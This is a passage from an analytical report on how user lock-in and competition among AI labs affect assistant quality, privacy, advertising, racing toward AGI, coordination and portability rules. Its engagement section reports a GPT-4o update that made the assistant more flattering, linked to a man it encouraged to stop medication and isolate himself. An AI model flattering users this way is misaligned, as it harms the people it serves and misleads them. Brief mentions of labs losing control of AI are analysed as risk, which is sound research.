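Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area. Using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, they compared results for the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor arrived. The new competitor raised a car's chance of passing the whole inspection by nearly ten percentage points. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%,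 so the share of cars rejected fell by about half. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%.

Pass rates started rising at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because the existing firm wanted to build a reputation for easy passes while it still had every customer. The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This may explain why the effect was small in New York, where most stations already faced substantial competition.

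Firms in Chile also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers still learn about a fault when the inspector lets it pass, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Unlike faulty brakes, a faulty exhaust gives drivers hardly any reason of their own to fix it.

One proposal is for the government to give each area to a single vehicle inspection firm, chosen by competitive tender, or to assign drivers to a station and tax those who switch. Either policy would deliberately create a switching cost to protect people other than the customer. But a Chilean monopolist still has to win its next tender and can lose its concession for cheating, whereas AI assistant companies don't need a government concession to serve their market.

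An assistant's filter against cyberattacks resembles an emissions test, because some customers would prefer a more lenient one. A lab with captive customers could keep a strict filter without losing the security engineers it annoys. A strict testing station keeps its own customers' dirty cars off the road, but a strict filter at one lab helps less because a refused attacker can try another lab.

### English hospitals

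Competition between English hospitals seems to have saved lives. In 2006 the National Health Service (NHS) began offering patients a choice of several hospitals for planned treatment, while the government was also introducing fixed payments for each patient. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) describes a study of these reforms by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper. They found that the 30-day survival rate after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, with no detectable increase in spending.

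Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so they probably benefited from something hospitals did to attract other patients. A later study found that hospitals facing more competition were better managed. Patients who could choose moved towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival records.

The same reform seems to have made some planned operations worse. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, measured how many patients had to return to hospital as emergencies within 28 days. The reform added about six such returns per thousand hip replacements at a hospital with an average number of competitors, compared with a hospital that had none. The average before the reform was 57 per thousand. For knee replacements, the reform added three returns per thousand to an average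 of 19, and the study found no effect for heart bypass operations.

Moscelli and colleagues think money explains the difference. By their rough estimate, hospitals lost more on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass, and a hospital that loses money on each patient has little reason to attract more by providing better care. Labs may be in a similar position with people on free plans. If a free user costs more to serve than she will ever bring in, her freedom to leave puts no pressure on the lab.

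In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and the people buying their services had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in *Competition and quality* that more competition in that period was associated with higher death rates after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Hospitals apparently reduced waiting times, which buyers could see, and let less visible aspects of care get worse.

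### Facebook's privacy terms

Facebook offered its users less privacy as they became easier to keep. The lawyer Dina Srinivasan argued in 2019 that Facebook promised strong privacy while it was competing with MySpace and other social networks, and that it backed down in 2007 when users objected to Beacon, a program that published what they bought on other websites. In 2014, after most of those rivals had faded, Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to target ads.

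The order of events fits her argument. But Facebook also went public in 2012, and online advertising became much more profitable over the same decade, so Facebook's privacy terms might have worsened even if MySpace had survived. Facebook also had a direct network effect that assistants lack, because its users' friends were on it.

### When competition helps

The studies of testing stations and hospitals disagree about whether competition is good for quality, but the cases differ in ways that could explain why:

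| Case | Who suffers from poor quality | What buyers could judge | How sellers earned money | Effect of competition on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People nearby | Which stations pass cars easily | Fixed fee, often with later repairs | Worse |
| Heart attacks after 2006 | The patient | Some hospital records | Fixed payment per patient | Better |
| Hips and knees after 2006 | The patient | Some hospital records | Fixed payment, at a loss | Worse |
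| Heart attacks in the 1990s | The patient | Very little | Prices that hospitals competed on | Worse |

Competition improved quality where poor quality harmed the customers themselves, they could recognize it, and the seller wasn't losing much money on each customer. Paying users of AI assistants are in roughly that position with reliability, and with privacy when they know what the lab does with their conversations. Lock-in probably harms these users because it weakens competitive pressure that would otherwise improve quality.

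Protection against misuse is more like an emissions test, because some customers want it to be lenient. Easier switching might even push labs to provide less of it, and lock-in could help a little to preserve it. But most drivers want an easy pass, while most people who use assistants never ask for anything dangerous, so labs are probably under less pressure to be lenient than testing stations are.

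### Advertising in assistants

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States. Lock-in may have made this less risky for OpenAI. Users in Zou's survey valued freedom from sponsored answers at $6.46 a month, so someone who would lose $12 a month by leaving would accept sponsored answers and stay. The loss to users from OpenAI's advertisements is probably smaller than $6.46, since OpenAI says it keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers.

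The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* blames competition itself for the loss of privacy in behavioural advertising, which targets people using what companies have learned about them. According to the British competition authority, firms that give up this kind of advertising earn around 70% less advertising revenue. A firm that respects its users' privacy therefore has less money to spend on attracting more of them, and each new competitor is another company that profiles people. On this view, competition improves privacy only when firms make money by serving their users' interests.

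ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell by about a third in the year before it introduced advertisements. OpenAI was therefore facing more competition, which is evidence against the simple explanation that it added advertisements because its market power had grown. But its long-standing users may still have been captive, and a company that is losing newcomers to its rivals has more reason to earn money from the people who stay.

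Most of the Institute for New Economic Thinking's evidence comes from Google, Meta and Amazon, whose combined share of advertising spending outside China rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 51.9% in 2023. These companies compete fiercely for people's attention but also have substantial market power, so evidence from them can't separate the effects of competition from those of market power.

How a lab earns its money may matter more than lock-in or competition. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the same companies, but Anthropic has said that it will keep Claude free of advertising. It depends much less than OpenAI on consumer revenue, so it had less to gain from showing advertisements to people who don't pay.

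### Engagement and flattery

Advertising also gives a company a reason to prolong conversations. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that Meta's AI tools increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%. That extra time earns money on a service that sells advertisements, but under a flat subscription it uses the lab's computing power and brings in nothing directly. A lab whose subscribers are already captive therefore has little reason to keep them talking.

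A lab has more reason to design its assistant for engagement before its customers are captive. Each conversation adds to the history that a customer would lose by leaving, and a subscriber who uses the assistant every day is less likely to cancel. Competition for new customers could therefore encourage this kind of design even at a lab that never shows advertisements.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more flattering. The Institute for New Economic Thinking connects this behaviour with the case of a man whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to see less of his friends and family. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later described the problem as a "blind spot".

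Customers tend to like flattery at the time, as they do a lenient emissions test, but the harm from flattery falls on the customers themselves. Competition can correct it only if people recognize it. The quick withdrawal suggests that flattery is bad for business when it is obvious enough to attract complaints. A milder version might win customers, particularly if labs train their models on users' ratings.

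Firms don't necessarily neglect captive customers, even though theory predicts that they will. OpenAI temporarily gave in to users who protested over GPT-4o, although they were among the hardest for a rival to win and some had come to depend on the model's warmth.

Researchers could investigate the causes by giving each assistant the same bad plans and false claims every week and recording how often it agreed and how many advertisements it showed. Competition would be the more likely cause if an assistant became more flattering soon after a rival launched a popular product, while lock-in would be more likely if the change came after switching had become harder for users, for example because the lab had improved the assistant's memory.

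## Does having fewer labs make frontier development safer?

One assistant can have most of the users while several labs compete to develop the most capable models. This is roughly the situation today. ChatGPT has by far the most users, yet OpenAI has no comfortable lead in research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

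Lock-in among assistants would reduce the number of frontier labs only if labs with few users could no longer pay for research. So far they have found the money elsewhere. Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. It also raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising revenue. Lock-in would matter more if investors would fund only labs whose customers were locked in, or if labs came to depend on users' conversations to train better models.

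Even then, losing an American lab might still leave more than one or two companies competing. Amodei thinks Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

### Why more labs might mean more risk

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI. In the model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, so a careful team can lose to an equally skilled one that takes more risks. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, teams may also take more risks when they know more about each other's progress.

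Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited staff and computing power between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms leads the industry to devote more of them to speed, because each firm has more rivals to beat.

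If there are enough labs, they keep racing even when each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose two labs are racing, and AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every lab loses 150, whoever builds it. Otherwise, the winner gains 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25. A lab that drops out while its rival carries on still faces the catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −75. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −50. Each lab therefore prefers to race, although both would be better off if neither did.

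More money can make the race to AGI safer or more dangerous. It always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also leave them enough for safety work. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's suggestion to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Profits from locked-in customers could provide similar support in a market with few labs, but in a crowded market they might only speed up the race.

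In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far two rival firms will advance a technology before they stop. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again but keeps earning from the technology it already has. Only advancing the frontier creates a risk of disaster. A firm therefore continues as long as the percentage increase in its profits from a further advance exceeds the added chance of disaster.

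Suppose each month of progress carries a risk of disaster, which starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. After ten months, another month's progress would raise a monopolist's profits by 1%, which only matches the risk, so it stops there. A firm with an equally advanced rival gains more from progress because it can also take the rival's customers. If another month would still raise its profits by 3% after 30 months, the two firms will stop somewhere between month 10 and month 30. The total risk of disaster is about 5% by month 10 and 36% by month 30.

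These limits assume that each firm can see when the other stops and trusts it to behave rationally. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster, because neither can count on the other to follow if it stops. This differs from the 2016 result about information because knowing that a rival has stopped is reassuring in a way that knowing it is close behind may not be.

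### Two, three or four labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding labs. It models the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Development is usually safer when labs go slower, because they learn more about safety before AI reaches each new level. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and if they avoid one, the winner gets a commercial prize.

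| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the research share that would be best for the labs as a group if every lab had to adopt it. Development is much slower under this rule than in the race because labs acting together accept a delay in exchange for a smaller reduction in danger. Gan measures danger as a running total of monthly risk. Under the common rule, labs accept a month's delay if it lowers this total by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to make up for earning their money later.

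A lab racing two others ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to them. Before it will accept a month's delay, it therefore requires the delay to reduce catastrophe risk by 0.75 points, three times what it would require if it counted that harm. Fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, so the lab keeps speeding up until a month's delay would reduce the risk by about 8.3 points. The threshold is 5.0 points with two labs and 10.6 with four.

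These numbers illustrate an argument and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The row for three racing labs is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. If racing at full speed carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead, the common rule would reduce that risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main version.

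The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers while they race. In the model, four racing labs spend 95% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, which leaves none for serving customers. A real lab would lose its revenue long before that point and might then be unable to pay for the race. A lab with many paying customers has more to lose by taking computing power away from them, so real labs would probably race less hard than those in the model, especially in its most extreme cases.

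The number of labs is also not always decisive. If every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### How lock-in could affect the race

Gan's model has no switching costs, so applying it to lock-in is an inference. If one of three racing labs dropped out because lock-in left it with too few customers, then in the model the other two would slow down and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53%.

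But lock-in would also make winning more valuable, because the winner's customers would stay longer. Gan varies the share of the industry's future value that labs compete for; they keep the rest whoever wins. With three labs, raising the contested share from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the risk from 49% to 81%. The 81% figure is again for labs that have stopped serving customers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

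Lock-in could also make a head start more decisive. In the main version of the model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. Gan suggests that a lead may matter less when customers can switch to a later AI model. Halving the contest's sensitivity to a lead cuts the risk to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

The two effects can cancel out. Under Gan's formula, if one of the three labs left but a one-year lead multiplied the odds by 4.7 instead of 2.5, the remaining two would race as hard as the three had. If a lead multiplied the odds by more than that, the race would be more dangerous than before, even with one fewer lab.

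Lock-in could also shrink the prize for winning the race if most customers had chosen a lab before the race was decided, because the second-place lab would keep its customers and the winner would have fewer to gain. As with early releases, lock-in therefore encourages racing most strongly when few customers are locked in. For now, it seems more likely to change the size of the prize than to remove a competitor, since investors are still funding labs that have few consumers.

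### When one lab slows down

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

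The delay will probably slow dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The extra time could still improve the next model's security and alignment, which this estimate doesn't measure.

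Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland predicts that keeping this promise throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

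Using the same group's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is so short that the promise is barely worth making, as he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

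Gan considers a much more drastic case, in which one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power for the whole period. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. A six-week delay by one lab should achieve far less.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a believable commitment by one company would lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. With two labs, a small slowdown by one always encourages the other to slow down too. With three, this happens only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Restraint by one lab may therefore be more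 effective when it has fewer competitors.

Several labs say they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both favoured a pause on that condition. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of slowing AI development. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

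However, a lab can easily agree in public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, not just occasional decisions to slow down.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide further oversight.

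The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it leaves open whether these steps could become law. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord has been described as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, with companies policing themselves.

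The accord doesn't limit how fast the labs develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't weaken their incentive to race. It could still reduce risk by making them devote more computing power to safety. If all three labs devoted 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. They would undo part of the benefit by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, again leaving nothing for customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

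This comparison doesn't show how well the audits will work, because Gan doesn't model auditing. An auditor who found a serious flaw might persuade a board to delay a release even without a limit on speed. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so competitors and customers may not find out whether a lab is keeping its promises.

### Antitrust and agreements between labs

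An agreement among the labs could come closer to Gan's common rule, but competition law makes such agreements risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways labs could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to one another, and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause resembles an agreement to restrict output, which cartels use to keep prices high. Accident reports could also reveal commercially sensitive plans. Even where cooperation would be legal, fear of an investigation may stop labs from trying it.

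American law allows some cooperation. Gan points to guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which has the authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason". They weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition before deciding whether it is illegal. A shared safety standard should therefore be easier to defend than an agreement on prices.

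A limit on the pace of research is harder to classify. It could prevent a catastrophe, but labs that agreed to release better models less often would face less pressure to cut the price of their existing ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes some useful kinds of coordination as legally difficult and says they would need government support. The accord could raise antitrust questions because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards.

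The labs would also have to detect cheating, because a lab that secretly broke the rule would gain a lead while the others stayed slow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms may restrain themselves without government help if racing is dangerous enough, but that this becomes harder when they can hide their most advanced work. The longer a firm can keep its progress secret, the further ahead it can get before its rival responds. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, partly so they can verify promises to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators on this basis.

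In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6%. So even though risk falls with fewer labs in this model, it gives little support for a merger where such a rule could be enforced.

### The dangers of having few labs

Adding labs increases danger when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. If each of three labs had a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%. But adding labs provides protection when the others can make up for one lab's failure. If each had a 5% chance of being out of service on a given day, all three would be out together on only about one day in 8,000. Both figures are right only if the labs fail independently, and labs with similar technology may fail together.

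The withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 was a mild example of such a failure. Users could switch to OpenAI or Google, even if moving a complicated application took weeks. Had Anthropic been the only frontier lab, those users would have had to rely on older or less capable models until the government reversed its decision. Hospitals and governments that depended on one lab could also keep using its model after learning of a serious flaw, because stopping would be too disruptive.

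Rivals can also find problems that a lab misses in its own models. Felstead argues that joint testing helps labs avoid their individual blind spots, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in 2025. If there were only one lab, outside evaluators would depend on it for access and would have no comparable model to judge its safety against.

A lab's employees have more influence when they can leave for a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in the strategy, but the mechanism is plausible, and it requires at least two labs competing for the same people.

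With fewer labs, each would also hold more power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei named AI companies as a major source of risk. They control large data centres and the most advanced models, and some can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Lock-in would increase that influence, because people who find an assistant hard to leave might keep relying on it even after they begin to distrust the company behind it.

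Rivals also limit a lab's power, as OpenAI did when it made a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic lost its contract. A sole supplier could have insisted on stronger protections against surveillance, but it could equally have demanded something harmful, and the government would have had no alternative.

Safety rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's proposals, which include letting the government block models that fail safety tests, would burden smaller competitors and developers of open models. A rule that kept out a competitor could still prevent a disaster. But a large lab can more easily afford audits and lawyers, so even rules that treat all companies alike may reduce the number of labs.

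The race models leave out this kind of power. The danger they include is a catastrophe that destroys the labs' own profits, which a monopolist in the models has a strong reason to avoid. But a company could avoid that catastrophe by keeping perfect control of its AI and still use the AI to manipulate elections or crush competitors.

Labs' goals can matter more than the number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly supported project that put safety ahead of speed could make the whole race safer despite adding a competitor, partly by encouraging private labs to be more cautious. But a government that ran such a project would gain some of the same power that makes a dominant private lab dangerous.

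## What would rules on portability, interoperability and disclosure change?

Governments can also weaken lock-in directly by requiring companies to let customers take their data elsewhere, to open their software to competing assistants, or to tell customers more about what they are buying. Most of the rules that already affect assistants come from the European Union, which passed the main ones before any popular assistant had persistent memory.

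| Rule | What it makes easier | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Taking one's own data to another company | In force since 2018 |
| EU Data Act | Changing cloud supplier | In force, with a ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027 |
| Digital Markets Act decision on Android | Using a rival assistant on an Android phone | Binding, with a main deadline of August 2027 |
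| EU order on WhatsApp | Reaching rival assistants through WhatsApp | Temporary order while the investigation continues |
| US judgment on Google Search | Offering rivals to Gemini on new phones | Issued in September 2025, and both sides appealed |

### Taking data to a rival

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format. They can also ask the company to send the data directly to another company, where technically feasible. The right applies only if the company processes the data with the person's consent or under a contract.

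The GDPR's right to data portability covers personal data that someone has "provided" to a company, so its application to an assistant's memory depends on what that word includes. In 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities included data that a company observes, such as someone's search history, but not what the company infers from it. A user in Ireland could therefore demand her conversations and the facts she asked her assistant to save, but probably not its conclusion that she likes short endings. A profile that a model has written from her own words is harder to classify.

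Article 15, the right to see what data a company holds about you, does cover inferred data. It doesn't require a format designed for importing, but that may hardly matter, because a language model can read almost any text. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* similarly suggests that assistants may not need the converters that other online services use to exchange data.

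The Data Transfer Initiative, whose backers include Google, Meta and Apple, proposes that users should be able to move any personal data a company uses to customize its assistant. This would include inferred preferences but not the model or its training data. The Initiative also wants companies to transfer data directly to each other, in both directions, after each has checked the other's security and privacy practices. It has piloted a registry of companies that have passed such checks. In *A turning point for AI portability*, the Initiative says direct transfers remain rare despite Article 20 of the GDPR, and doubts that technical difficulty is the reason. Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, argues that good voluntary tools could make further regulation unnecessary.

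The Data Act will probably help companies more than it helps the gardener. From 12 January 2027, cloud suppliers can no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring their data out. Customers will still pay ordinary service fees, their own migration costs and some charges for using two clouds at once, according to Nordqvist's *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (2026). Suppliers may also charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, according to *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. If the nursery with the trade assistant needs $40,000 of engineers' time to change labs, abolishing a $300 transfer fee cuts the cost by less than 1%.

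*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission package that would amend the GDPR and the Data Act to reduce companies' compliance costs. Member governments agreed their position on the data and privacy rules in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament must also approve the final text.

### Access to phones and messaging apps

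The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants free access, as good as Gemini's, to 11 features of Android phones, such as reading the screen and acting inside other apps. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page lists the features and gives a deadline of 1 August 2027 for nearly all of them. The features include tasks in Gmail and Google Calendar, so a rival assistant could do more of the gardener's work while she kept her Gmail address.

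Google may restrict the five most sensitive features, such as operating other apps in the background, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Independent certifiers will help judge which assistants qualify. This gives rival labs a commercial reason to improve their security, since a lab whose assistant fails would lack features its competitors have. But Google will draft the terms that its competitors must meet. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* questions whether the Commission can supervise all this, because the order increasingly prescribes outcomes, which take more staff and judgement to check than technical interfaces do.

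A second decision entitles providers of chatbots with search functions to buy anonymized data from Google Search from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that both decisions are binding, though fines would require a separate investigation. The search data could help a small lab give better answers, but it doesn't help users move their history.

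ICLE points out that the act may not cover standalone assistants, because they don't clearly fit its list of services. In that case, Google must open its phones to ChatGPT, but OpenAI, which has the most users, has no duty under the act to make ChatGPT easier to leave. The Open Markets Institute and others have asked the Commission to bring chatbots within the act. If ChatGPT became a gatekeeper service, OpenAI would have to give users continuous, real-time access to their data, which goes well beyond an occasional download.

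Italy's competition authority (AGCM) gave lock-in as one of its reasons for acting in the WhatsApp cases. When it began investigating Meta's assistant in July 2025, it warned in *A576* (2025) that users could become "locked in" as the assistant's answers improved with the information they supplied. After Meta barred rival assistants from WhatsApp that October, AGCM (2025) reasoned that more than 37 million Italian users would get used to the only assistant on offer, and that a final ruling would come too late to reverse this. In December, AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the ban.

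Meta readmitted rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp in March 2026 but charged them a fee, which the European Commission regarded as a ban in practice. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old, free terms (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other huge companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. Italy's regulator closed its own case because the Commission's now covers Italy, according to Armellini (2026) in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*.

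Nobody has yet tested the Italian prediction about lock-in. People stop using Meta AI's separate app at a high rate, but those who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp may behave differently, because they open WhatsApp whenever they message friends.

US judge Amit Mehta found that Google had kept its default position in search through unlawful agreements, and in September 2025 he barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini app. Google can still pay a phone maker to promote Gemini but can't require it to exclude ChatGPT. A later ruling limited default contracts to one year. When a contract expires, a user may already have a year of history with the default assistant, so a new contract with a rival would mostly affect people buying their first phone.

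### Phone number portability

Economists have measured the effects of a similar rule for mobile phones. Americans who changed carrier had to give everyone they knew a new number until November 2003, when regulators began requiring carriers to let customers keep their old one. In a 2011 study, Minjung Park found that prices then fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes, 5% on medium plans and 7% on the largest. The heaviest users of AI assistants might also gain most from portability, since they have the longest histories to move.

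Sean Lyons compared countries in a 2006 study and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching where a transfer took no more than five days, but had no clear effect where it took longer. The GDPR gives companies a month to answer a request for data, and longer for complicated requests. The export tools assistants already offer are usually much faster, so a legal right may matter mainly as a guarantee that labs won't withdraw those tools.

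Portability will probably do less for AI assistants than it did for phones, because a phone number works just as well with a new company, while a year of conversations may be less useful to a new assistant. The phone studies also measured prices and switching, not safety, so they can't show how easier switching would affect it.

### Release dates when users can leave

The effect on safety that users notice is fairly predictable. When leaving cost the gardener $12 a month, she put up with contractors reading her conversations. If portability cut that cost to $4, she would leave because of the contractors, but not because the lab trains on what she types.

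Portability also reduces the reward for launching first. In the race example based on Choi and colleagues' model, both labs skipped testing when 60% of the customers of a lab that launched early were tied to it. If portability cut that share to 20%, both labs would test.

But that model starts with labs that have no customers. Where people already have assistants, portability lets all of them switch whenever a new model comes out, so a lab that delays could lose users it would otherwise have kept. Suppose a lab has a million users who each bring in $5 a month, and it spends an extra month testing a new model while a rival releases one just as good. With strong lock-in, the lab keeps all its users, but the newcomers it would have won that month choose the rival and stay there for 20 months. If switching is easy, the lab loses some existing users as well as the newcomers, but all of them move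 to it when its delayed model arrives.

| Newcomers lost in the month | Cost of delay with strong lock-in | With easy exit, if 5% of users leave | If 30% leave | If 60% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $2.5 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $3.1 million |
| 5,000 | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |

In the growing market, the lab loses less from the delay when users can leave easily, unless nearly half of them do. In the mature market, easy exit makes the lab lose more from the delay once about one user in ten leaves. Portability could therefore slow the race to win customers for agents, which few people have set up yet, and speed up releases of ordinary chat assistants, which most people who are likely to use one already have.

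The effect of these rules depends on how many users switch when a better model appears, how soon they return, and what else makes them switch. Egan and colleagues found that paying subscribers switch more often around major releases, so some users are already willing to switch. If users left a faulty new model as readily as they adopted it, a lab would gain little by rushing one out, but this applies only to faults that users can see.

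If most subscribers can already switch fairly easily, rules that make switching even easier could also make labs somewhat less careful, because the labs would have less profit to lose in a scandal.

The Android order will allow a partial test. After August 2027, researchers could count how many Europeans leave an assistant within a month of a rival's release and how many come back, and compare Android users with iPhone users in the same countries. If the gap between the two groups widened, interoperability would be making more users open to switching. Showing that this made labs hurry would require evidence from inside the labs, since they usually choose release dates for the whole world.

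### What users need to know before they leave

Rules that make switching easier improve safety only if users can tell which assistant is safer. In the earlier example, a safer rival won only 8% of a lab's users, because only 16% could tell that it was safer and only half of those were willing to move. If portability made all of them willing, the rival would win 16%. If disclosure instead tripled the share who could tell, it would win 24%. With both, it would win 48%, because the two effects multiply.

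Publishing information isn't enough to achieve that, since most users don't know even the training policies that companies already publish. People did take these policies into account in Zou's choice experiment, which showed them next to the price. A disclosure rule might work best if it required every company to state a few facts in the same words at sign-up, including who can read conversations and how long the company keeps them. Someone would also have to check the statements, or a careless lab could make the same promises as a careful one.

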